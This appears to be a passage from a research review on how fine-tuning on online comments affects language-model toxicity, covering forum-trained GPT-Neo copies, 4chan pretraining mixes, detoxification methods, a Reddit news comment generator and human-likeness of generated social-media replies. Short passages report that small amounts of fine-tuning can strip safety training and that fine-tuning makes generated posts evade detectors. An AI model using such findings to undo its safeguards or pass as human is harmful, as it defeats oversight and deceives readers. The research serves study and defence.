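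*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes explanations for why fine-tuned models can forget their safety training. Some researchers find that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small part of the weights, so a little further training can undo it. Others describe a kind of elasticity, in which further fine-tuning moves the model back towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training did.

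Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they complied with more than half, even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training. Complying with a harmful request is different from writing a rude comment, but preventing either depends on safety training staying in place.

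Toxicity can also rise after training on text that is wrong but not rude. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 10 to 1,000 incorrect answers to trivia questions. The copy trained on 800 had the highest mean Perspective toxicity score, 0.24. Online comments contain many false statements as well as insults, so both may affect the toxicity of a model trained on them.

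The toxicity of models that people have fine-tuned for practical purposes is just as hard to predict. Hawkins and colleagues tested 12 popular variants of the same six models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Eight were more toxic than the original, and four were less toxic, by at most 0.3 percentage points overall. The largest rise was in a variant of Phi-3-mini, from 3.5% to 10.0%.

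The developers' intentions did not reliably predict a variant's toxicity. Toxicity rose from 6.3% to 10.0% in an "uncensored" variant of Llama-2-7B, but only from 0.6% to 0.8% in a Gemma-2-2B variant with a similar purpose. Two variants of Llama-3.1-8B were meant to improve its German and its Chinese. On the most toxic prompts, toxicity fell from 7.2% to 5.7% in the German variant and rose to 10.2% in the Chinese one. None of the variants came with published safety results, so a developer who starts from one needs to measure its toxicity before fine-tuning it on comments.

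### What a control adds

A study of comment data should therefore include a second copy of the model, fine-tuned in the same way on harmless text. Let $G_0$ be the model's toxicity before fine-tuning, $G_h$ its toxicity after training on harmless text and $G_c$ its toxicity after training on comments. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$G_c - G_0 = (G_h - G_0) + (G_c - G_h)$$

A rise in toxicity after fine-tuning on comments can include both the effect of fine-tuning itself, such as any loss of safety training, and the extra effect of the comments. For example, if a model's toxicity score is 0.07 before fine-tuning, 0.12 after training on harmless text and 0.18 after training on comments, the total rise is 0.11. Fine-tuning itself accounts for 0.05 of that, and the comments account for the other 0.06.

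A developer can use this split to choose a fix. Removing hostile comments from the training data can reduce only the second part. Reducing the first part takes another method, such as repeating the safety training afterwards or filtering the output. The split doesn't affect whether the model amplifies its source, since $G_c - S$ is the same whatever caused it.

The choice of harmless text might affect $G_h$, so encyclopedia summaries could give a different value from civil forum comments. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations, and found that training on them weakened safety. Civil comments from the same forum, equal in number and length to the comments under study, would make a better control because the two training sets would differ mainly in hostility.

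In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), researchers continued pretraining language models on mixtures of "junk" and control posts from X. Risks on two safety tests increased after training on either kind of post, and they did not rise steadily with the share of junk. Because the control posts also increased risk, the junk content can't be blamed for all of the increase.

### Six communities and a base model

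Starting from a base model largely avoids the problem, because a base model has no safety training to lose. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open base model, separately on text from six online communities:

- r/WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum about trading stocks and options
- several Reddit forums about cryptocurrency
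- posts and comments from all over Reddit that mentioned COVID-19
- r/NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to pandemic restrictions, which Reddit later banned
- Ummah, a Muslim forum
- ChristianChat, a Christian forum

Each dataset contained 1.5 to 2.8 million post-comment pairs, and each copy went through its dataset twice. Copies that trained for longer tended to write about their forum's favourite themes regardless of the prompt.

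To study how the communities regard different groups of people, Wald and Pfahler wrote six templates, such as "What do you think about XYZ?", and filled them with words for 15 groups defined by gender, race, sexual orientation, religion or wealth. Every model, including the original GPT-Neo, answered each of the 266 prompts 50 times. Detoxify scored the toxicity of the answers, and VADER, a tool that rates text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), scored their sentiment. The averages below give each of the 15 groups equal weight.

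| Training data | Mean toxicity | Lowest and highest group | Mean sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-Neo) | 0.06 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.25 |
| ChristianChat | 0.06 | 0.02–0.14 | 0.22 |
| Ummah | 0.08 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.15 |
| COVID-19 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.26 | 0.01 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.16 | 0.12–0.23 | 0.21 |
| r/NoNewNormal | 0.20 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.04 |
| r/WallStreetBets | 0.40 | 0.31–0.51 | 0.00 |

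These differences are far larger than those between Churina and Jaidka's copies. The r/WallStreetBets copy was more than six times as toxic as the original model, and nearly everything it wrote contained abuse or talk of banning a user. Training on ChristianChat left average toxicity almost unchanged. Dataset size can't explain the contrast, because the r/WallStreetBets and Ummah datasets each had about 1.9 million examples, yet the r/WallStreetBets copy scored 0.40 and the Ummah copy scored 0.08.

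The two religious forums serve as an unplanned control, showing that fine-tuning GPT-Neo on millions of forum posts does not in itself make it much more toxic. The higher scores of the other copies must therefore come mostly from the content of their data. This is the best evidence among these experiments that models learn toxicity from the comments they are fine-tuned on.

Wald and Pfahler did not report toxicity scores for the training comments, so their results don't show whether the fine-tuned models amplify the toxicity of those comments. The prompts were also unusual for the communities that wrote the comments. People on r/WallStreetBets mostly discuss stocks, and their remarks about Muslims or women may be more or less toxic than their remarks about options trading.

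Wald and Pfahler warn against comparing raw scores between models, because some datasets are more negative overall due to their subject. They preferred to compare groups within each model, which makes sense for measuring bias. The COVID-19 copy's average sentiment, for example, is close to zero, probably in part because people discussing a disease mention illness and death. This section is about toxicity, though, so the overall level of each copy matters.

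The differences between groups are less reliable. In all seven models, toxicity was highest for prompts about homosexual people, but the classifier scores the word "gay" as toxic in itself, and replies often repeat words from the prompt. This classifier flaw affects every model, so comparing models on the same group is safer than comparing groups. For prompts about homosexual people, mean toxicity ranged from 0.141 in the model fine-tuned on ChristianChat to 0.506 in the one fine-tuned on r/WallStreetBets, a gap too large for the flaw to be a likely explanation.

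Fine-tuning widened some gaps in sentiment between groups and narrowed others. The original GPT-Neo was more positive about Christians than about Muslims, by 0.130 on the sentiment scale. The difference grew to 0.236 in the ChristianChat copy and shrank to 0.031 in the Ummah copy. The gap between rich and poor people fell from 0.420 in the original model to 0.086 in the cryptocurrency copy. VADER counts "rich" as a positive word and "poor" as a negative one, which inflates this gap in every model but doesn't obviously explain why it shrank.

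A developer who checked only the average could miss such changes. The copy fine-tuned on r/NoNewNormal had a mean toxicity of 0.197 for prompts about Jewish people and 0.107 for prompts about Christians, compared with 0.047 and 0.022 in the original model.

### Varying the share of 4chan text in pretraining

Communities differ in many ways besides hostility, including their topics and slang. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of toxic text more directly, but in pretraining. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on C4, a large collection of filtered web text, and added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The same board supplied the training text for GPT-4chan, a model whose comments later appeared on the site. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in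 steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

The models then continued 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmless and toxic statements about minority groups. Perspective scored the toxicity of the output, here from 0 to 100. Toxicity rose as the 4chan share increased up to 20%. At 10%, it had risen from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

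A rise of 15 points from a 10% share may look like amplification, but a perfect model of the mixture could behave in the same way. Half-sentences that tend to draw out toxic text are more common on 4chan than in filtered web text, so the prompt itself is a clue about which kind of text to continue. If 4chan makes up a share $q$ of the training text, and a prompt is $L$ times as likely in 4chan text as in C4, then the chance that such a prompt comes from 4chan is

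$$\frac{qL}{qL + 1 - q}$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $L = 5$, this is 36%, so a model that had learned the mixture perfectly would continue the prompt in the style of 4chan more than a third of the time. By the same reasoning, a comment generator trained on several forums will respond to an angry prompt mostly in the style of the angriest forum, even if that forum supplied only a small part of the data.

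Li and colleagues then applied several methods for reducing toxicity to all of these models. They used a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. They also used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights. To steer a model, they first found the 30 components whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text, then pushed that activity in the harmless direction at every step.

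| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

With every detoxification method, the model trained partly on 4chan text ended up less toxic than the one trained only on filtered text, despite starting out more toxic. DPO lowered its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 13.0 but barely changed the other model's score. With DPO, results were best when 4chan made up 10% or 15% of the training data and slightly worse at 20%.

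Li and colleagues explain this through the way a model represents concepts. A model stores many concepts as directions in a space that has fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so some of the directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of concept $i$. A value near 1 means that the concept shares its direction with another one. If toxicity overlaps with, say, informal language, then pushing a model away from toxicity also damages its informal writing. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

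The evidence for the same process in Olmo-1B is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of individual components. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text, but more of its components yielded very accurate classifiers, and steering relies on those components.

Strong steering also raised the loss on ordinary web text, from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model with 10% 4chan text and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the model without it. Weak steering barely raised the loss and still lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 49.5 to 16.3.

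In this experiment, the toxic text came first and the methods for reducing toxicity came last. Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on comments reverses that order, and the results from Dolly suggest that late training can weaken earlier safety work. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding hostile comments makes a comment generator easier to control. The finding is more relevant to a developer who plans another round of preference training after the comments, or who can steer the finished model. Even for them, the evidence comes from models with about a billion weights whose pretraining data included 4chan.

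### Taking toxic text out

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes the opposite approach, in which models were trained on versions of the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-Neo, with toxic text filtered out. A filter that discarded about 9% of the data lowered toxicity from 44.4 to 39.9 on non-toxic prompts and from 88.9 to 83.3 on toxic ones. A milder filter that discarded less than 3% lowered toxicity on toxic prompts further, to 80.4. Filtering also made the models slightly worse at recognising toxicity, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that models exposed to 4chan were better at it.

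Training on civil text seems to have a more limited effect after pretraining. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on non-toxic text made models less likely to write toxic text without a prompt, but they could still be prompted to produce it. The paper suggests that models may memorise toxic examples from pretraining, or that such examples may be especially hard to unlearn.

A newer approach rewrites the hostile passages. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, started with a dataset of hate speech and had a language model reword each text while keeping its meaning. To suppress toxic wording, they trained a second, small model on the original hate speech and penalised the tokens that this model favoured most strongly. They generated several rewrites of each text at different temperatures and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similar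 meaning. They then fine-tuned older base models on these rewrites.

For GPT-2 XL, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.42 to 0.18, and expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.43 to 0.20. These figures may overstate the method's effect, because Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to score the final models. Hostility that Detoxify misses could remain in the rewrites and also go undetected in the models' output. The approach could still help a developer who wants a model to learn a forum's topics and opinions without its insults, since deleting every hostile comment would also delete the opinions those comments contain.

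Shao and colleagues did not vary how much of the fine-tuning text was toxic, and that is the most useful next experiment for comment generators. A researcher could take one forum, build training sets of equal size on the same topics with different shares of hostile comments, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each. Plotting each copy's toxicity $G$ against the toxicity $S$ of its training comments might give roughly a straight line:

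$$G = a + bS$$

If the models reproduce the toxicity of their sources, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. If they keep some toxicity regardless of what they are trained on, $a$ is positive. If they respond only partly to the toxicity of the comments, $b$ is below 1.

In that last case, whether a model amplifies toxicity depends on the forum. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.7$, a model trained on a mild forum with a source level of 0.10 would score 0.12, amplifying the toxicity. The same model trained on a forum at 0.30 would score 0.26, attenuating it. The model's score would equal the source level at about 0.17, so researchers who studied forums on either side of that point could report opposite results for the same model and both be right.

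## A comment generator trained on Reddit news discussions

Researchers at the University of Oxford and BBC Research & Development fine-tuned a language model on comments from r/news and found that its comments scored much like those of the forum's users on 14 Perspective attributes. Their paper, *Intent Factored Generation*, is about making generated text more varied, and toxicity is only a side check, but the check is useful because it compares generated and human comments from the same forum.

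### The r/news data and the model

Ahmed and colleagues took the comments from Pushshift, a Reddit archive. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) reports that more than 100 peer-reviewed publications had used the archive by late 2019. Ahmed and colleagues date the comments to January to December 2023, but their paper still contains a note to check this. A sample article on the November 2023 conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supports the dates. The researchers released the comments without usernames and warn that models trained to mimic readers could produce fake comments to manipulate opinion.

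The training set contains about 60% of the pairs, and the test set contains the latest 20%. If users posted at a steady rate all year, the test set starts in mid-October, days after the war between Israel and Hamas began. People may well have been angrier then than during the training months. The published comparison uses the test set, so a model whose comments were as toxic as those in the test set could still be more toxic than the comments it was trained on.

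The fine-tuned comment model was most likely Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model that Alibaba released in 2024, though Ahmed and colleagues never specify this. They call the models in the comment experiment Qwen models, and elsewhere they identify Qwen2.5-7B as the base model they trained. Some of the model's garbled comments contain Chinese characters, which is weak further evidence. The code released with *Intent Factored Generation* requires access to Llama 3.1 for this experiment, but the researchers used Llama models for other jobs, such as labelling training data.

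If the model was a base model, the experiment is more like Wald and Pfahler's work with GPT-Neo than like the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the model's comments are more likely to closely match human ones.

### Choosing keywords before writing the comment

The researchers fine-tuned the model in two ways. In direct generation, it writes a comment straight from the article. In intent factored generation, it first writes a few keywords for what the comment will be about (its "intent"), then writes the comment from the article and the keywords.

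The second method needs training data with keywords, so a Llama 3 model labelled every human comment. One example in its instructions is a comment that asks what the cartel has to say about all this, with the keywords "Cartel, Say". If $i$ stands for the keywords, $p$ for the article and $r$ for the comment, the loss for one example is

$$-\log M(i \mid p) - \log M(r \mid p, i) = -\log M(i, r \mid p)$$

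This is the ordinary loss for predicting the keywords and the comment together. A model that fitted the data perfectly, with a temperature of 1 in both steps, would therefore write each comment as often as people do:

$$\sum_i P(i \mid p)\,P(r \mid p, i) = P(r \mid p)$$

Writing keywords first shouldn't change toxicity in itself, but using a separate temperature for each step can. Ahmed and colleagues use a high temperature for the keywords, to get varied ideas, and a lower one for the comment, to keep the wording sensible.

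One of the sample articles is about radiology students who scanned a "Fiji mermaid", a 19th-century sideshow curiosity that seems to combine parts of several animals. With a keyword temperature of 0.7 and a comment temperature of 0.5, the model drew the keywords "Fiji, Mermaid" and wrote "Fiji Mermaid? I thought they were from Japan?" On another try it drew "Renovate, Mermaid" and wrote "I'm going to renovate my house into a mermaid." The second comment is grammatical but makes no sense because of the keywords the model had drawn.

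The researchers measured variety by having a language model sort the 15 comments on each article into groups with similar meanings, then computing the entropy of the groups. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common meanings that would have the same entropy. For the mermaid article, direct generation at a temperature of 0.7 had an entropy of 0.72, or about two meanings, and the keyword method had 1.95, or about seven. Coherence, which is 1 minus Perspective's score for incoherence, was almost the same for both, at 0.62 and 0.61.

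The researchers redacted one of the keyword method's comments on the mermaid story because it was too toxic to print, the only redaction among the paper's 60 sample comments. An accurate model of r/news would occasionally write something vicious under a harmless story, so one such comment is weak evidence that the model amplifies toxicity.

### How closely the comments match human ones

For the main comparison, the model wrote 15 comments on each of 100 articles with each method, and Perspective scored them. Ahmed and colleagues conclude from a plot of score distributions for the test set and the two methods that both methods match the human comments closely. The text gives no average score for any attribute and no share of comments above a threshold, so readers can judge the match only from the plot.

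Matching TOXICITY scores are the most relevant evidence of whether the model reproduces the hostility of r/news. Matching INFLAMMATORY scores add to that evidence because the attribute also covers provocation without insults. LIKELY_TO_REJECT is less informative because many Reddit one-liners probably score high whether a person or the model wrote them, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

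The other attributes also vary in how well they work as tests. INSULT, PROFANITY and IDENTITY_ATTACK are fair tests, since comments on news often contain all three. ATTACK_ON_COMMENTER is a poor test because the dataset has only top-level comments. On UNSUBSTANTIAL, the researchers report that the keyword method scores significantly higher than direct generation, so at least one of the methods must differ from the human comments. Their claim that both methods match people on this attribute therefore can't be quite right.

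How large a gap could this comparison miss? Suppose toxicity scores have a standard deviation of 0.17, in the middle of the range in Churina and Jaidka's data. The mean of 1,500 independent comments then has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.17}{\sqrt{1500}} \approx 0.009$$

Comments on the same article tend to be similar, so they provide less information than independent ones. If their correlation is 0.1, the margin of error grows to about 0.013, before allowing for any error on the human side. The sample is large enough to detect a difference of 0.02 in mean toxicity. That difference would be amplification or attenuation of 10% if the human mean were 0.20, but it would be hard to see on a plot of whole distributions from 0 to 1.

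Showing that two groups are the same takes a different test from showing that they differ. A researcher would choose the largest gap that doesn't matter, say 0.02, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.02 and 0.02. With a margin of error of 0.013, the measured difference would have to be smaller than 0.007. Ahmed and colleagues do not report such an equivalence test.

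The plot's caption doesn't give a temperature either. Profanity under direct generation rises with temperature, so direct generation can't match people equally well at every setting. If the plot combines comments from several temperatures, overly mild output at low temperatures and overly coarse output at high ones could average out.

Matching averages across 100 articles could also hide large errors on individual articles. Suppose human comments average 0.10 on a story about a zoo and 0.40 on one about a shooting, while the model's comments average 0.25 on both. The overall averages are identical, but the model is far too hostile about the zoo and too mild about the shooting. Low temperatures can cause the opposite error by making heated threads more hostile and quiet ones calmer. A researcher could check for both errors by comparing the average human and generated scores for each article.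 The dataset has about 40 human comments per article, which is enough for a rough comparison across 100 articles.

Ahmed and colleagues plotted how the 14 scores correlate with each other in human and generated comments. Such plots can show whether, for example, insults and inflammatory language occur together as often in the model's comments as in human ones, but not whether the model's hostile comments appear under the same articles as the human ones.

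The experiment also lacks toxicity scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the match came from training on r/news. A base model shown a few example comments might have scored about the same. The researchers could have checked this fairly easily, since they also prompted base and instruction-tuned Qwen models, without fine-tuning, for comments on the same articles. For those comments, they report only variety and the temperature at which the text broke down. The commands that come with the code of *Intent Factored Generation* cover the prompted version of the comment experiment, so anyone checking the fine-tuned result has to train the model first.

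### Why profanity rises with temperature in only one method

Profanity rose with temperature under direct generation, but not under the keyword method when only the keyword temperature increased. Ahmed and colleagues suggest this may be because the keyword method's comments are more diverse, citing the method's higher UNSUBSTANTIAL score as a sign of that diversity.

This explanation is weak. UNSUBSTANTIAL measures how trivial or short a comment is, so a hundred copies of "lol" would score high despite having no diversity. It is also unclear why varied comments should contain less swearing, since people can swear about many different things.

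A simpler explanation is that the two methods apply the higher temperature to different words. Direct generation applies it to every word of the comment. The keyword method applies it only to the keywords, then generates the comment at a lower temperature (0.5 in both sets of published samples). Most swear words would appear in the comment rather than in the keywords.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 20% of human comments on an article start from an angry idea and the rest from a calm one. People swear in 30% of the angry comments and 5% of the calm ones, so 10% of all comments contain swearing. Suppose also that a model has learned these numbers perfectly, and that temperature acts once on the choice of idea and once on the choice to swear. If the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the model would behave as follows.

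| Method | Comments with swearing, temperature 1 | Comments with swearing, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 10% | 26% |
| Keywords first, with the comment always at 0.5 | 3% | 5% |
| Keywords first, with the comment at the same temperature as the keywords | 10% | 26% |

Holding the comment temperature at 0.5 removes most of the increase, even though the model draws more angry ideas than before. Diversity does not contribute to the increase. The example also implies that the keyword method should produce less swearing than people do at these settings, which is hard to reconcile with the reported close match.

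Comment length may also contribute. If each word has a 0.5% chance of being a swear word, a 40-word comment has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a ten-word comment has a 5% chance. Comments that Perspective rates as unsubstantial are often short, so the higher score could simply reflect comments with fewer words that could be swear words. The researchers' clue would then be relevant, but for a different reason from the one they give.

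Some of the rise under direct generation may come from text that no longer reads as a comment. At a temperature of 1.2, the direct samples on Bankman-Fried's conviction include fragments of code, Chinese characters and invented words, and their mean coherence is 0.26. The keyword method's comments, with a keyword temperature of 1.2 and a comment temperature of 0.5, have a coherence of 0.53. A swear word among random words raises the profanity score, but a reader would probably see a malfunction rather than an insult.

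The researchers could settle the question with comments they have already generated for a separate test of variety and coherence, in which they set both temperatures of the keyword method to the same value. If profanity rose in those comments as much as under direct generation, the low comment temperature would be the likely cause. If it did not rise, writing keywords first would have some effect of its own. Comparing comments of equal length would show how much of the remaining difference comes from brevity.

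Choosing keywords first doesn't reliably make a model milder in other settings. In a chatbot experiment in the same paper, models trained with DPO scored worse with keywords than without them on six of 15 undesirable traits, and as well or better on the other nine.

### Comments that moderators had already removed

The model's comments may match only those that remain on r/news after moderation. When a Reddit moderator removes a comment, the placeholder "[removed]" replaces its text, and an archive that copies the comment afterwards gets only the placeholder. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) uses these placeholders in Pushshift data to count removals across 50,690 Reddit communities, but they don't show how toxic the removed comments were. *A Longitudinal Study of Italian and French Reddit Conversations* (2024) identified 26,000 removed comments in r/italy and 40,000 in r/france, and excluded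 them from its Detoxify scores because the text was gone.

Ahmed and colleagues don't describe how they handled removed comments. They presumably discarded the "[removed]" placeholders, since the model would otherwise have learned to write them. The text of some removed comments may still be in the dataset, because an archive keeps the original wording if it copies a comment before it is removed. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) used the Pushshift archive this way to recover 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 communities in 2017 and 2018.

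Archiving comments before they were removed may not have worked as well for the r/news data. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) notes that Pushshift fell outside Reddit's terms of service in April 2023, about a third of the way through the year that the r/news dataset covers. It is unclear how quickly anyone copied comments into the Pushshift archive after that, and so how much removed text the dataset contains.

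Missing comments can change some measures of toxicity in the source comments much more than others. Suppose users post 100 very hostile comments, each with a toxicity score of 0.80, and 900 others that each score 0.15. Moderators remove 60 of the hostile comments, along with 20 of the others for reasons such as spam.

| Measure | All comments posted | Comments left after moderation |
|---|---|---|
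| Number of comments | 1,000 | 920 |
| Mean toxicity | 0.215 | 0.178 |
| Share scoring above 0.7 | 10% | 4.3% |

Mean toxicity falls by about a sixth, but the share of very hostile comments falls by more than half. A model that learned the remaining 920 comments perfectly would match the toxicity of its training data but write very hostile comments less than half as often as the forum's users do.

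Moderation affects what "as toxic as r/news" means, although it doesn't bias the comparison with the test set, because the test comments come from the same archive and went through the same moderation. Someone reading the forum sees roughly the comments that the model learned from, while a moderator also sees the removed ones. To that moderator, the model could look better behaved than the users even if it only copied comments that earlier moderators had let through.

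To measure the toxicity of everything people post, researchers have to record comments as they appear, before moderators remove any. For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers logged Reddit comments continuously from May 2016 to March 2017, identified the ones that moderators had removed in the past day, and looked up the original text in their log. They recovered about 4.6 million removed comments. The same procedure on r/news would measure the toxicity of its comments both before and after moderation. A comment generator could be as toxic as the comments left after moderation but much less toxic than everything people had posted.

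## Generated replies compared with human replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

The r/news model's comments scored much like those of the forum's users, but on other sites some researchers find generated replies milder than human ones, and others find them more toxic. One possible reason for the disagreement is that many of these researchers only prompted a model instead of fine-tuning it on comments. Some prompts contained little more than a user's political leaning, while others included dozens of that user's posts.

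### How often a classifier can spot a generated reply

In the broadest comparison, Pagan and colleagues had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and the Reddit forum r/politics, each in the style of a particular user. Eight of the models were small, with roughly four to eight billion weights, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. The test set had 20 real replies from each of 250 users on X and 492 on Reddit. On Bluesky it had 20 from each of 59 clusters of similar accounts.

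They tried five set-ups, each of which added something to the one before:

1. a plain request for a short reply
2. a description of the user, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier replies
3. ten of the user's earlier replies, as examples of style
4. other relevant posts by the user, which a similarity search picked out
5. fine-tuning on the training replies

The fine-tuned models still received the description, the examples and the extra posts. Pagan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning with a plain prompt, so their results only show what fine-tuning adds to a very detailed prompt.

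For each set-up, a classifier was trained to tell generated replies from an equal number of human ones, so guessing would be right half the time. When the models had only the description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every site. Each model's best set-up lowered the classifier's accuracy, usually by about 10 percentage points. Base models were the hardest to detect, with an accuracy of roughly 75% to 85%.

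These percentages put a minimum on how much the two sets of replies differ. If $d$ is the total variation distance between them, then on a balanced test

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1 + d}{2}$$

so an accuracy of 80% means that $d$ is at least 0.6. At that distance, the argument that a near-perfect model must have near-human toxicity doesn't apply.

The generated replies could still be as toxic as human ones, since a classifier might reach 80% accuracy from differences in vocabulary or length alone. Some of the accuracy may also come from differences in topic, because Pagan and colleagues drew the human replies at random from the training set instead of using the real replies to the same posts.

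### Why the importance of toxicity has no direction

Pagan and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to distinguish generated replies from human ones. Its inputs were features such as length, hashtags, emojis, sentiment and the toxicity score from toxic-bert. They ranked the features by how much each helped the classifier tell the replies apart. When the prompt contained only a description of the user, toxicity was among the top features for nearly all the models. In the best set-ups, it became less prominent on Bluesky but rose into the top three on X and Reddit.

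A feature is important if it helps the classifier in any way, so toxicity's high ranking doesn't show that the generated replies were more toxic. Toxicity would rank just as high if the models were far too polite, and it could rank high even if the average toxicity were identical. Suppose 90% of human replies score 0.02 and the other 10% score 0.92, while every generated reply scores 0.11. Both averages are 0.11, but a decision tree could separate the two groups perfectly by labelling everything between 0.05 and 0.50 as generated.

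The rise in toxicity's importance on X and Reddit also doesn't mean that the toxicity gap grew, because importance is relative. If toxicity accounts for 15% of the total and hashtags and emojis for 40%, a better prompt that fixes the hashtags and emojis leaves toxicity with 15 parts out of 60, or 25%, even though toxicity hasn't changed. Pagan and colleagues fairly conclude that their methods corrected emotional tone less well than other features, but the results don't show that the methods made replies more toxic.

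Their paper doesn't report average toxicity for either generated or human replies, so which were more toxic can only be inferred. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that the generated replies were too mild. Instruction-tuned models were easier to detect than base models, as one would expect if safety training had made them unusually polite. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes hostile replies rarer wherever most people are civil. And they describe the models as failing to capture the spontaneous, emotional side of human conversation.

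In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) report a difference in toxicity between generated and human posts on X. They took 11,000 human posts on 11 controversial subjects, such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and had GPT-4o summarise the topic and stance of each. Several models then wrote a casual post from each summary, including GPT-4o without extra training and a version fine-tuned on up to 2,000 older tweets about random topics.

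GPT-4o used fewer offensive words than people did when it was only prompted, and about as many after fine-tuning. The researchers checked the posts against a list of offensive words and compared them using the rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a random generated post ranks higher than a random human post minus the chance that it ranks lower. The correlation was −0.11 with prompting alone and 0.02 after fine-tuning. Dawkins and colleagues treat values between −0.1 and 0.1 as no effect.

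Most posts contain no offensive words, which keeps the first figure small even if human and generated posts differ substantially. For example, if 15% of human posts and 4% of generated ones contained an offensive word (both percentages are invented), the correlation would be −0.11. The word list is also crude, since it misses hostile remarks that contain no swearing. The baseline is human posts on the same subjects, so the result doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model was more or less offensive than the tweets it learned from.

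### Whether fine-tuning makes replies harder to detect

Dawkins and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made generated posts much harder to detect. A classifier they trained specifically to recognise GPT-4o's output had an accuracy of 99.9% for the prompted version and 71.6% for the version fine-tuned on the larger set of tweets.

In the experiments by Pagan and colleagues, fine-tuning did not reliably make generated replies harder to detect. Adding ten example replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding other relevant posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning after that made replies from several instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but made those from some base models considerably easier to detect.

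The two results are compatible because the models started with very different prompts. Dawkins and colleagues gave GPT-4o a topic summary and an instruction to write casually, so it could learn from examples of how people write on X only through fine-tuning. The models that Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned already had a detailed prompt full of the user's own writing. A base model with that much to imitate may gain little from fine-tuning, which can also introduce new quirks.

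Toxicity might follow the same pattern. Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model should make it much more toxic than a plain prompt would, but the difference should be smaller if the prompt contains many hostile examples. In Churina and Jaidka's Twitter experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo was still much milder than people after seeing a few example posts, which fits the first prediction. However, newer models prompted with 30 examples can be more toxic than people even without fine-tuning.

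### Agents that imitate particular users

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, built agents modelled on 1,186 people who discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. Each agent was a language model prompted to imitate one of these people, with no fine-tuning. It replied to the same tweet that the real person had answered, which gives a better human baseline than a random sample of replies.

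The generated replies came from six models, a larger and a smaller one each from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), Mistral and DeepSeek. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only the conversation and a number for the person's political leaning. In the few-shot condition, it contained the person's usernames, profile text and 30 of their tweets.

About 5% of the human replies had a Perspective toxicity score above 0.6. Zero-shot agents rarely scored that high. Few-shot agents did so more often, and both Google models went from below the human rate with zero-shot prompts to above it with few-shot prompts.

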